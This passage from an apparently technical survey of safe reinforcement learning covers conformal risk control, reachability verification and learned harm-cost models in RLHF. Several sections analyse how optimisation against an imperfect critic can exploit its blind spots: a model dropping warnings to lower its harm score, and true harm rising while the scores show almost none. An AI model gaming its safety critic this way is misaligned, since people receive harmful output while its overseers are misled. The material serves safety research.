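If the designer could also see the next case's loss, they could choose the smallest setting $\lambda^*$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. This choice doesn't depend on which case is new. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of them, its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the average. The actual rule counts the new case's loss as the largest possible, so its setting is at least as strict as $\lambda^*$. A stricter setting can't increase the loss, so the new case's expected loss under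 the actual rule is also at most $\alpha$.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the critic. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 actions failed and that the critic outputs random numbers. A threshold that lets through nine of the 100 failures then also lets through about 9% of the safe actions, so the filter meets its limit by blocking about 91% of all actions. A better critic would block fewer safe actions.

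The statement holds for any number of observations, though with fewer than 99 the filter must block everything, because $1/(n+1)$ alone exceeds 1%. It holds on average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 1,000 observations, the filter's true rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and it exceeds 1% for roughly 46% of such sets. A designer who wants more certainty can use methods that meet the limit with a chosen probability, such as the Seldonian algorithms that Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. Prinster and colleagues note that such guarantees are more conservative.

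The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot's policy changes. A policy trained to pass the filter will propose actions whose risk the critic underestimates, and these are not exchangeable with the recorded actions.

### Choosing a policy breaks the ordinary guarantee

One could instead calibrate the policy itself, by estimating the risk of several candidates and deploying the least cautious one whose estimated risk is acceptable. But the loss for a given action is then fixed, and the setting only changes how often the agent takes that action. A less cautious policy may be riskier overall without being riskier at every step, so the condition that a stricter setting never increases the loss no longer holds.

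Suppose there are 20 candidate policies, each of which fails in 12% of episodes, and the limit is 10%. The designer tests each policy in 200 episodes and applies the rule above, which passes a policy that fails at most 19 times. Each policy has about a 16% chance of passing, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. A search that starts with the least conservative policy and stops at the first one that passes will therefore almost always accept a policy that exceeds the limit.

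Prinster and colleagues search in the opposite direction. They start from a policy known to be safe, test progressively bolder ones, and stop as soon as one fails. In the example, this search would get past the first of the 20 policies only 16% of the time.

Even this does not fully restore the guarantee, as they show with an example of three cases. With a limit of 0.10 and a maximum loss of 0.15, the losses are:

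| | Boldest setting | Middle setting | Cautious setting | Safest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Two of the cases are calibration data and the third is the new one. A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 0.15. If case 1 is new, every setting passes, so the search stops at the boldest. It stops at the middle setting if case 2 is new and at the cautious one if case 3 is new. The new case has the maximum loss of 0.15 every time, so the expected loss is 0.15 rather than 0.10.

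The example works because replacing a single observation completely changes where the search stops. Prinster and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee with an extra term that is small when the search result is stable.

### Conformal policy control

Their method for policies, conformal policy control, needs a safe policy $\pi_0$, records of its actions and losses, and an optimised policy $\pi_t$ of unknown risk. It builds a range of policies between the two by limiting how much more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy does:

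$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a|x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_t(a|x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a|x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the situation. A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. The limit $\beta$ thus controls the density ratio, on which the error bound for a shifted policy depends.

To estimate the risk of each of these policies, the method reweights the safe policy's records by this ratio, $w_i=\pi^{(\beta)}(a_i|x_i)/\pi_0(a_i|x_i)$. The agent can calculate it because it knows the action probabilities of both policies. Starting with the smallest $\beta$, the method raises it for as long as

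$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,l_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha ,$$

where $l_i$ is the recorded loss and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the next action could have.

The agent chooses each action by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, and draws again if it rejects the action. Suppose there are two actions, one risky and one ordinary. The safe policy takes the risky action 1% of the time, the optimised policy takes it 50% of the time, and $\beta=10$. The agent accepts the risky action 20% of the times it is drawn and always accepts the ordinary one, so the risky action's share falls from 50% to about 17%. If $\beta$ is small, drawing from the safe policy with a corresponding acceptance rule is more efficient. In both versions, a designer can change the limit without retraining either policy.

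### How much the weights rest on

Under the fully optimised policy, the risky action has a weight of 50. In 1,000 calibration samples from the safe policy it appears only about ten times, so the estimate of its risk rests on about ten observations. Suppose that it appears exactly ten times, that it truly fails 20% of the time, that the ordinary action never fails, and that the limit is 5%. The optimised policy then has a true risk of 10%. What the method deploys depends on how many of the ten observations were failures:

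| Failures among the ten | Probability | Share of the risky action after calibration | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 26% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 17% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 10% or less | 2% or less |

The average true risk is 4.2%, which is within the limit. But in one calibration out of nine, the method deploys the optimised policy unchanged, at twice the permitted risk. The guarantee allows this because it covers only the average.

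The theorem states that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the expected relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration observation is replaced by another. With a limit of 5% and a maximum loss of 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 raises the guaranteed figure to 9.75%. Stability is hard to achieve when failures are rare, because a few observations then determine the result. In the table, a single additional failure reduces the share of the risky action from 26% to 17%.

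The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, the records come from several policies, which makes the exact weights intractable to compute. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate $w_{\max}$ by the largest weight in a sample, which can be lower than the true maximum. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the version they ran.

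### The experiments

The first of the three main experiments tested the search from safe to bold, but did not test how well the method controls a policy. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, divided into individual claims. The method removed claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase this loss. If an answer has two claims, a true one with confidence 0.6 and a false one with confidence 0.7, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raises the false share from 50% to 100%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average false share was at or below the target for every target level. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more.

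In the second experiment, a learner chose which examples to add to its training data, using datasets on a robot arm, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. An artificial constraint ruled out unusual examples, which an uncertain learner tends to choose. With a limit of 0.2, conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the desired level while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control.

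In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. With limits above 0.6, the method controlled this share and found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. In another optimisation task, with a limit of 0.4, the method kept the violation rate well below the limit, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings tried.

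These results support the claim that caution can improve performance when violations waste effort. But an infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation, and nobody would accept the same limits if violations caused injuries. With a limit of 0.1% and a weight of 50, the term for the next action alone would require about 50,000 calibration samples before the method could deploy the optimised policy, even if no sample contained a failure.

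### What the method needs to know

The guarantee requires a starting policy whose true risk is already at most $\alpha$. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a weak requirement, because any existing policy with acceptable risk will do. That may be right for a hospital or a factory with years of records. A new kind of robot has no such policy, except perhaps standing still, which provides no data about walking. An action that the safe policy never takes also remains forbidden at every $\beta$, since $\beta$ times zero is zero.

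The environment must be stationary, because the weights correct for changes in the agent's behaviour but not for changes in the environment, such as new patients or icy roads. Losses must have a known maximum, and somebody must record them, because unrecorded harm counts as zero. The method also controls only the expected loss, so it does not rule out rare but severe outcomes.

Long episodes are also difficult because the method's objective draws situations from a fixed distribution, whereas a robot's actions determine which states it meets next. One could treat a whole episode as a single action, but the weights would then multiply from step to step, as in the earlier example with ten junctions.

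### Verifying a learned safe set

With a good simulator, designers can test the learned criterion directly on as many new states as their computing resources allow. Researchers in control theory do this for the safety values learned in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. There, $V(x)$ is the smallest distance to danger along the path from state $x$ under optimal control, so the sign is reversed and higher values are safer. If $V(x)$ is zero or less, the system cannot avoid failure within the time considered. These states form the backward reachable tube, and all other states are safe.

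Computing $V$ on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions, and three cars, each with a position and a heading, already have nine. DeepReach instead trains a neural network $\tilde V$ to satisfy the differential equation that the true $V$ obeys. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, observe that $\tilde V$ can deviate significantly from $V$ even when the training loss, which measures the error in the equation, looks low. They improve the training by adding approximate solutions from simulated trajectories, but still correct the finished function with calibration data.

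The simplest way to correct for error in the learned value is to find $\delta$, the highest learned value of any state from which the learned controller fails, and accept only states with $\tilde V(x)>\delta$. But a single badly misjudged state can raise $\delta$ enough to exclude a large part of the safe set.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, developed a method that tolerates some failures. The designer picks a margin $\delta$, draws $N$ random states from the set where $\tilde V(x)>\delta$, simulates the learned controller from each of them, and counts the number of failures $k$. If $\epsilon$ satisfies

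$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta ,$$

then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the limit on the policy.) The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true unsafe fraction were $\epsilon$. For 1,000 simulations without a failure and $\beta=5\%$, the bound is 0.3%, and with five failures it is about 1.05%.

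In the three-car example, Lin and Bansal set $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$. Accepting some failures reduced the assured safety from 99.999% to 99.974% and increased the volume of the safe set by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81. They call this a small decrease in safety, but the bound on the unsafe fraction rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%. Whether the larger safe set is worth the weaker guarantee depends on how harmful a collision would be.

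A confidence level as strict as $\beta = 10^{-16}$ makes it safe to try many margins. If a designer tests 1,000 margins fixed in advance and keeps the largest set that passes, the chance that any of the 1,000 statements is false is still at most $10^{-13}$. A guarantee on the average loss doesn't provide this protection. Strict confidence is also practical in a simulator, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$. Assuring 99.999% safety at this level takes about 3.7 million simulations without a failure.

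### When a policy concentrates on the bad states

The bound applies to the share of sampled states that are unsafe. It limits the failure rate of a system that starts from a state drawn in the same way and then follows the learned safety controller. A task policy's actions affect which states it visits, so it may reach unsafe states more often than the sampling did. If it reaches them 1,000 times as often, an unsafe fraction of 0.026% becomes 26%.

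Visited states probably concentrate somewhat near the boundary of the safe set. A car taking the shortest route passes close to obstacles, and a safety filter typically hands control to the safety controller just inside the boundary. States with a true value slightly below zero and a learned value slightly above $\delta$ are likely to lie near the boundary too. Uniform sampling uses most of its simulations on states far from the boundary, where both the task policy and the safety controller can easily keep the system safe.

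Lin and Bansal's theorem allows any sampling distribution, so the designer can instead sample the states in which the current task policy hands over control. The bound then applies to those handovers. It stops applying when the policy changes, and further training against the same filter will tend to shift the policy towards the remaining errors, so the designer would have to repeat the test with new samples after each round of training. The simulations also rely on the specified model of the system's motion, so the bound does not cover a real car that brakes more slowly than the simulated one.

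### Safe on average or safe for each action

The filter with the useless critic stayed within its limit because it passed only 9% of proposals. A tenth of those failed, so 0.9% of all proposals passed and then failed. Yet each action that passed had a 10% chance of failure, the same as without the filter. A guarantee that averages over all cases is called marginal, and it can hold even when the risk of particular decisions is high.

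For example, suppose a car follows the vehicle ahead in 95% of decisions, with a 2% chance of failure, and overtakes in the other 5%, with a 40% chance. The overall failure rate is 3.9%, which meets a marginal limit of 5%, but overtaking far exceeds a 5% limit applied to each action. If overtaking earns more reward, an optimised policy will tend to use up the permitted average risk by overtaking.

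Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, developed a method that sets the limit separately for each action. A predictive model first produces a set of possible outcomes, such as diagnoses. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case result over this set, and that worst case serves as a certificate $\nu(x)$. If $u(a,y)$ is the benefit of action $a$ when the true outcome is $y$, the requirement is

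$$P\big(u(a(x),y)\ge\nu(x)\ \big|\ a(x)=a\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every action } a .$$

The marginal version omits the condition $a(x)=a$.

The prediction sets determine the actions, so changing a threshold moves calibration cases from one action's group to another. This means the groups can't simply be calibrated separately. Zhu and colleagues instead adjust the thresholds for all actions together, one per action, and include the new case with each possible outcome in turn. They prove that if the data are exchangeable and the number of actions is finite, the resulting sets contain the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every action.

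The experiment tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions: no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. The table compares the method with an earlier marginal method at $\alpha=5\%$. A critical error is a choice with a highly adverse result.

| | Marginal method | Action-conditional method |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the true diagnosis, all cases | 95.3% | 94.6% |
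| Set contains the true diagnosis, one target action | 87.1% | 92.7% |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Patients given no action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Patients sent for additional testing | 68.4% | 91.3% |

The marginal method achieved the promised 95% coverage overall but fell eight points short for the target action. The new method closed most of this gap. Its coverage for that action was still only 92.7%, although Zhu and colleagues describe its coverage as valid for every action. One possible reason is that the algorithm searches for the thresholds in a limited number of small steps, whereas the theorem assumes the exact solution.

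The fall in critical errors is large, but much of it may come from sending nearly everyone for more tests. Both methods rule out very little, since there are only four possible diagnoses and the average set grew from 3.25 to 3.37. Zhu and colleagues argue that this small increase shows the method isn't excessively cautious, but it only compares the method with one that already kept most diagnoses. ChatGPT, not doctors, assigned the benefits of each action, so the error rates have no direct clinical meaning. The experiment is better evidence that the marginal guarantee is weak than that its replacement would be useful in a clinic.

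A guarantee for each action still averages over the situations in which the agent takes that action, so it could hold for overtaking that is safe on dry roads but dangerous on ice. It also requires observations of every action. Under the rule for conformal risk control, a limit of 5% needs at least 19 relevant observations, even if none is a failure. If an action makes up 1% of the data, this requires about 1,900 samples in total. Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing continuous ranges, such as steering angles or motor torques, into a finite number of actions, to which their guarantee would apply. A finer division leaves fewer observations for each action.

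## Learned harm scores in the training of language models

A robot's safety critic can learn from accidents because the simulator records every collision, but nothing comparable records whether a language model's reply is harmful. Developers instead ask people to judge a sample of replies, train a model to predict these judgements, and use its scores as the cost in the constrained decision problem. This cost is therefore an estimate, and no signal from the environment corrects it.

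### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. The whole reply usually counts as one action, so errors don't accumulate over steps. But the number of possible replies is enormous, so the optimiser's curse can still be severe.

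A single score has to trade helpfulness against harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked people two separate questions, which reply is more helpful and which is more harmful, and trained a reward model $r$ and a cost model $C$ on the answers. Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(y\text{ is more harmful than }y')=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

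where $x$ is the prompt. If one reply scores 2 points higher than the other, people should call it the more harmful one 88% of the time. Safe RLHF then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le 0,$$

using a Lagrange multiplier and keeping the penalty on divergence.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons alone cannot determine which score separates harmful replies from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training loss that push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it.

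Negative costs weaken the constraint because harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If 95 replies score −2 and five score +20, the average is −0.9 and the constraint holds. In a typical robot task, costs are never negative, so a safe step cannot make up for a collision. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes the average constraint as a relaxation of a stricter requirement that every possible reply have a cost of at most zero, which is hard to enforce with neural networks. The paper also distinguishes the learned cost from an unknown true cost that determines people's choices. Its guarantees concern the true cost, but with a fixed dataset they depend on how well the data cover the possible replies.

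### How the cost model errs

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores from Safe RLHF's cost model depend more on alarming words than on meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The reply says that this isn't possible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. In another, someone wants sensitive information from government databases, and the reply is a refusal that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical. Both replies are safe, but the cost model scored them 0.80 and 0.70, which counts as unsafe.

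Errors like these can make a language model overcautious, but they can also lead it to omit warnings. If the word "dangerous" raises the harm score, the model can lower the score by dropping the warning and leaving the rest of the reply unchanged.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the comparisons. Five replies to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. Suppose all five replies are harmless, all scores start at zero, and every comparison and label has equal weight. Four comparisons each push the least harmless reply's score up with a strength of 0.5, while its label pushes the score down with a strength of 0.5. The first update therefore gives a harmless reply a positive score.

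The comparisons and labels don't contradict each other, because scores of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 agree with all ten comparisons and all five labels. A flexible enough model could reach such scores with more training. The error, which has been described as a structural flaw, therefore depends on limited training, limited capacity or inconsistent judgements.

As a replacement, Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 prompts and replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They then trained a language model against this classifier. To compare the two cost models, they took replies to 1,000 prompts from each language model, and human experts judged the replies:

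| Replies from | Cost model | Replies passed as safe | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| New language model | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| New language model | New classifier | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The new classifier blocks far fewer harmless replies than Safe RLHF's own cost model. Experts confirmed at least 714 of Safe RLHF's replies as safe, but the cost model passed only 86 of these, so it blocked at least 88% of them. However, a slightly larger share of the replies the new classifier passes is unsafe, and because it passes so many more replies, many more unsafe ones get through. A stricter threshold might change this, but the comparison uses only one threshold for each model.

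On XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that separates harmless questions with alarming words from harmful requests, the classifier gave Safe RLHF's replies 0.91 and the new model's 0.96. Safe RLHF's cost model gave them 0.07 and 0.32, which supports the claim about keywords. Human judges gave them 0.89 and 0.92. The classifier's scores were higher than the human judges' because it accepted some replies as appropriate that people did not, so they do not show greater accuracy.

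### What a high-confidence certificate covers

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the language model on the rest, using a pessimistic version of the cost constraint. The trained model then answers the $m$ reserved prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If $\bar C$ is the average score and $S$ the standard deviation, the method releases the model only if

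$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt m}\le 0,$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The theorem says that the chance of releasing an unsafe model is at most $\delta$.

"Unsafe" here means that the *cost model's* expected score exceeds the limit, so the certificate does not cover harm as people would judge it. With 4,000 prompts, an average score of −0.5, a standard deviation of 10 and $\delta=10\%$, the upper bound is about −0.3 and the language model passes. If the cost model scores these replies 1 point too low on average, their true average is +0.5. More prompts would shrink the statistical margin of 0.2 but not the 1-point error.

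The certificate is hard to interpret even as a statement about scores, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point. Adding 5 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged but turn the pass into a failure.

In 30 trials with $\delta=10\%$, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose expected score exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the theorem, but every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test detects unsafe models. The trials also used the same cost model to determine which outcomes counted as failures.

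GPT-4 provided a more independent check on 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied. This suggests that the extra caution reduced harm as well as the cost score, but the comparison doesn't show how often either model causes harm. The theorem also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase requests to evade detection.

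The guarantee in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has the same limitation, because the cost is again the classifier's score. The paper replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty weight and proves that the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. But in practice Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment, without using $R_{\max}$.

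### Gold and proxy scores

Measuring the effects of continued optimisation against a learned score requires a second score that the training doesn't use. Human judgement is too slow and expensive to collect at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of replies, and smaller "proxy" models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores.

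The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. One of their methods was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, and the gold score approximately followed

$$\text{gold}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D},$$

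where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 with about 150 replies and drops to 0.94 with 1,400. Larger proxies generally allowed more optimisation before the decline. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a divergence penalty acted much like stopping early, and did not give a better gold score at the same divergence.

These experiments measured general reply quality, not harm, and the gold scorer was also a model. The expert judgements that Pandit and colleagues collected allow a rough version of the test for harm. If training against a cost model teaches a language model to exploit its errors, each cost model should miss unusually many unsafe replies from the language model trained against it. The table does not show this pattern. Under both cost models, the unsafe share of passed replies is about a third lower for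 the new model than for Safe RLHF. This is mild evidence against heavy exploitation at that level of training. However, two of the four figures rest on only eight and thirteen unsafe replies, and we cannot tell from a single level of training whether true harm would rise again later.

Using the training score as the final measure can also exaggerate progress. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful replies, the new classifier rated 106 of the new model's replies safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. But the new model was trained on that classifier's score. In a separate comparison that didn't depend on the score, people judged the two models' replies to 1,172 prompts, and the new model won 59.5% of the time on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. The two results come from different prompts and measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't directly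 estimate the classifier's error.

### When a divergence penalty fails

The penalty on divergence from the original model works like behaviour regularisation in offline learning. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than a given size falls more slowly than exponentially as that size increases.

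Let the chance that the score overrates a random reply by more than $t$ be $1/t^2$. A policy could behave like the original model most of the time and, with a small probability $p$, pick one of these overrated replies. Its average error in the score's favour then rises by at least about $pt$, while its divergence is about $p\log(pt^2)$. With $p=1/\sqrt t$:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of overrated replies $p$ | Gain in average score | Divergence |
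|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | at least about 100 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | at least about 10,000 | 0.003 |

If the errors in a learned score are heavy-tailed, the score can rise without limit while the divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero, and the replies are no better. If the errors are normally distributed, a divergence of 0.13 can raise the average error by at most about half a standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimisation with a weak enough penalty on divergence achieves high true quality.

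They examined some open reward models and found tails that appeared light, so the theorem shows a possible failure but does not seem to describe those models. The limiting case also cannot occur with a bounded score, such as that of Pandit and colleagues' classifier, which always lies between 0 and 1. But a bounded score still allows serious error. If errors lie within a range of width 1, a standard inequality limits the change in the average error to $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence. This limit reaches 1, the whole range, at $D = 2$, which is about the divergence of best-of-20.

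### Training with an imperfect critic

Two studies from 2026 examine how much a critic's errors matter. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, deal with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task and can erode its safety. For each example $x$, a critic gives a risk score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$(1-\beta(x))\cdot\text{task loss}+\beta(x)\cdot\text{divergence from the original model},$$

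where $\beta(x)=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s(x)$. Riskier examples therefore change the model less.

If $r(x)$ is the true risk, the error in the weight is $(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,|s(x)-r(x)|$. Goel and colleagues assume that a combined measure of usefulness and safety changes by at most $L$ times any change in the weight. The average loss caused by critic error is then at most

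$$L\,(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\;\mathbb{E}\big[|s(x)-r(x)|\big].$$

The bound applies to the critic's average error over the fine-tuning data, which stay the same throughout training. Training therefore cannot shift the data towards examples that the critic misjudges, so average error is a sensible quantity to bound here. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples, and the bound does not cover that case.

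Goel and colleagues don't estimate $L$. As indirect evidence that the critic's error is small, they cite a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between its scores and human judgements. But a critic can rank every example correctly and still make large errors in scoring the dangerous ones.

The main test used five models fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, to about 97%. The adaptive method kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with 4.3% to 14% for a method with fixed constraints. Because every training example was harmful, a critic that always output "high risk" would also have done well.

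In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) train a language model that can issue a command to delete its last few words and continue differently. The model first learns this from examples with harmful passages inserted into safe text. Another language model then acts as a critic of the replies it generates during training, and reinforcement learning rewards safe replies and successful corrections.

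In a test on 100 hand-made pairs of prompts and replies, the critic was right 97.6–98.0% of the time, depending on the instructions it received. The pairs comprise 43 violations of high severity, 38 of medium and 19 of low, so the set apparently contained no harmless replies. If so, the figure measures how often the critic detects harm, but not how often it wrongly flags harmless replies.

Sel and colleagues then repeated the training with a weaker critic that was right 82.0% of the time. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 2–4%, compared with 1–2% with the stronger critic. When the attacker planted harmful text in the middle of a reply, the rate was 3–7% with both critics. The weaker critic's error rate was about nine times as high, but the models trained with it were only slightly less safe. In describing these tests, Sel and colleagues don't say who or what judged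 whether an attack had succeeded. This matters because a judge with the same blind spots as the critic would miss the same failures.

A good critic alone was also not enough. Reinforcement learning without the backtracking rewards lowered the attack success rate on the harmful requests only from 24–28% to 22–25%.

### Random mistakes and blind spots

A critic with 82% accuracy can still train a safe model if its mistakes are random. If it gives +1 to replies it classifies as safe and −1 to the others, and misclassifies any reply with probability 0.18, safe replies score 0.64 on average and harmful ones −0.64. Training still favours safe replies, but the signal is weaker. If the critic instead always misses one kind of harmful reply, that kind scores +1 every time. Both critics can have the same accuracy on a fixed set of test examples.

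A small calculation shows how a blind spot grows under optimisation. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy for a fixed learned reward and cost with a divergence penalty of weight $\beta$ and multiplier $\lambda$. It multiplies the original probability of each reply by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

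and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Take harmful requests that the original model refuses 20% of the time. In 78% of cases it gives a harmful reply that the critic recognises, and in 2% one that the critic always misses. The learned reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the cost is +1 for replies the critic considers harmful and −1 for the others, and $\lambda=1$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation:

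| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Harmful according to the critic | Actually harmful | Critic's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78% | 80% | 98% |
| 1 | 53% | 63% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 56% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 85% | 16% |

The critic never changes. Moderate optimisation reduces true harm, because harmful replies that the critic recognises decrease faster than those it misses increase. Stronger optimisation makes the model more harmful than at the start, even though the critic's scores indicate almost no harm.

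The outcome depends on the reward for complying. If refusing earned as much as complying, the missed replies would never exceed 2/22, or about 9%, of the total. The danger is therefore greatest when the reward model scores highly the replies that the critic misses. The critic would be 98% accurate on the original model's replies in either case. To detect the difference, people have to judge new replies from the optimised model, especially those that the critic passes.

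## What empirical tests of risk control establish

Outside language models, most of the evidence for safe reinforcement learning methods comes from simulators, which record the true cost of every episode.

### The standard test

Researchers typically use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of tasks in which simulated robots earn rewards for reaching goals or moving fast and incur costs for entering forbidden zones or exceeding a speed limit. They set a cost limit, often 25 per episode, and train each method several times with different random seeds, producing a different policy each time. They then report the average reward and cost of the final policies.

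Shared software has made this test easy to run. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) collects dozens of algorithms in one package. With a single command, the code for *SB-TRPO* (2025) trains all the methods in its comparison for 20 million steps, with five seeds and a cost limit of zero.

If one method has a clearly lower cost than another in a test, it probably controls that cost better on that task. The simulator measures the cost, so a critic that underestimates risk doesn't bias the measurement. But the result is weak evidence about other tasks, failures too rare to appear in the test, or harm that the cost leaves out.

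In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) re-examined the usual metrics. They trained five algorithms with three seeds on each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and tested each final policy in ten episodes. The table gives their results for SafetyPointCircle1, where a simple robot moves in circles and must stay within a permitted zone. The cost limit is 25.

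| | CPO | TRPO-Lag | WCSAC | SAC-LB | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 35.5 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 44.5 | 57.5 |
| Average cost | 13.2 | 74.7 | 92.7 | 119.5 | 182.4 |
| Average cost in the worst half of episodes | 24.5 | 140.1 | 139.6 | 137.8 | 202.3 |
| Cost per step during training | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Consecutive unsafe steps, last third of training | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

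Only CPO stayed within the limit. WCSAC is designed to limit the average of the worst half of outcomes, but that average was more than five times the limit.

Thirty episodes per method are enough to make a gap as large as 13 against 182 credible, but not the gap between TRPO-Lag and WCSAC. For TRPO-Lag's costs to average 75 overall, the better half of its episodes must have averaged about 9, so the standard deviation is at least 65. With 30 episodes, the standard error is at least 12, before counting any differences between seeds.

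The ranking also changed with the task. On SafetyPointGoal1, all five algorithms exceeded the limit, and TRPO-Lag had the lowest cost at 27.1, ahead of CPO at 42.6.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

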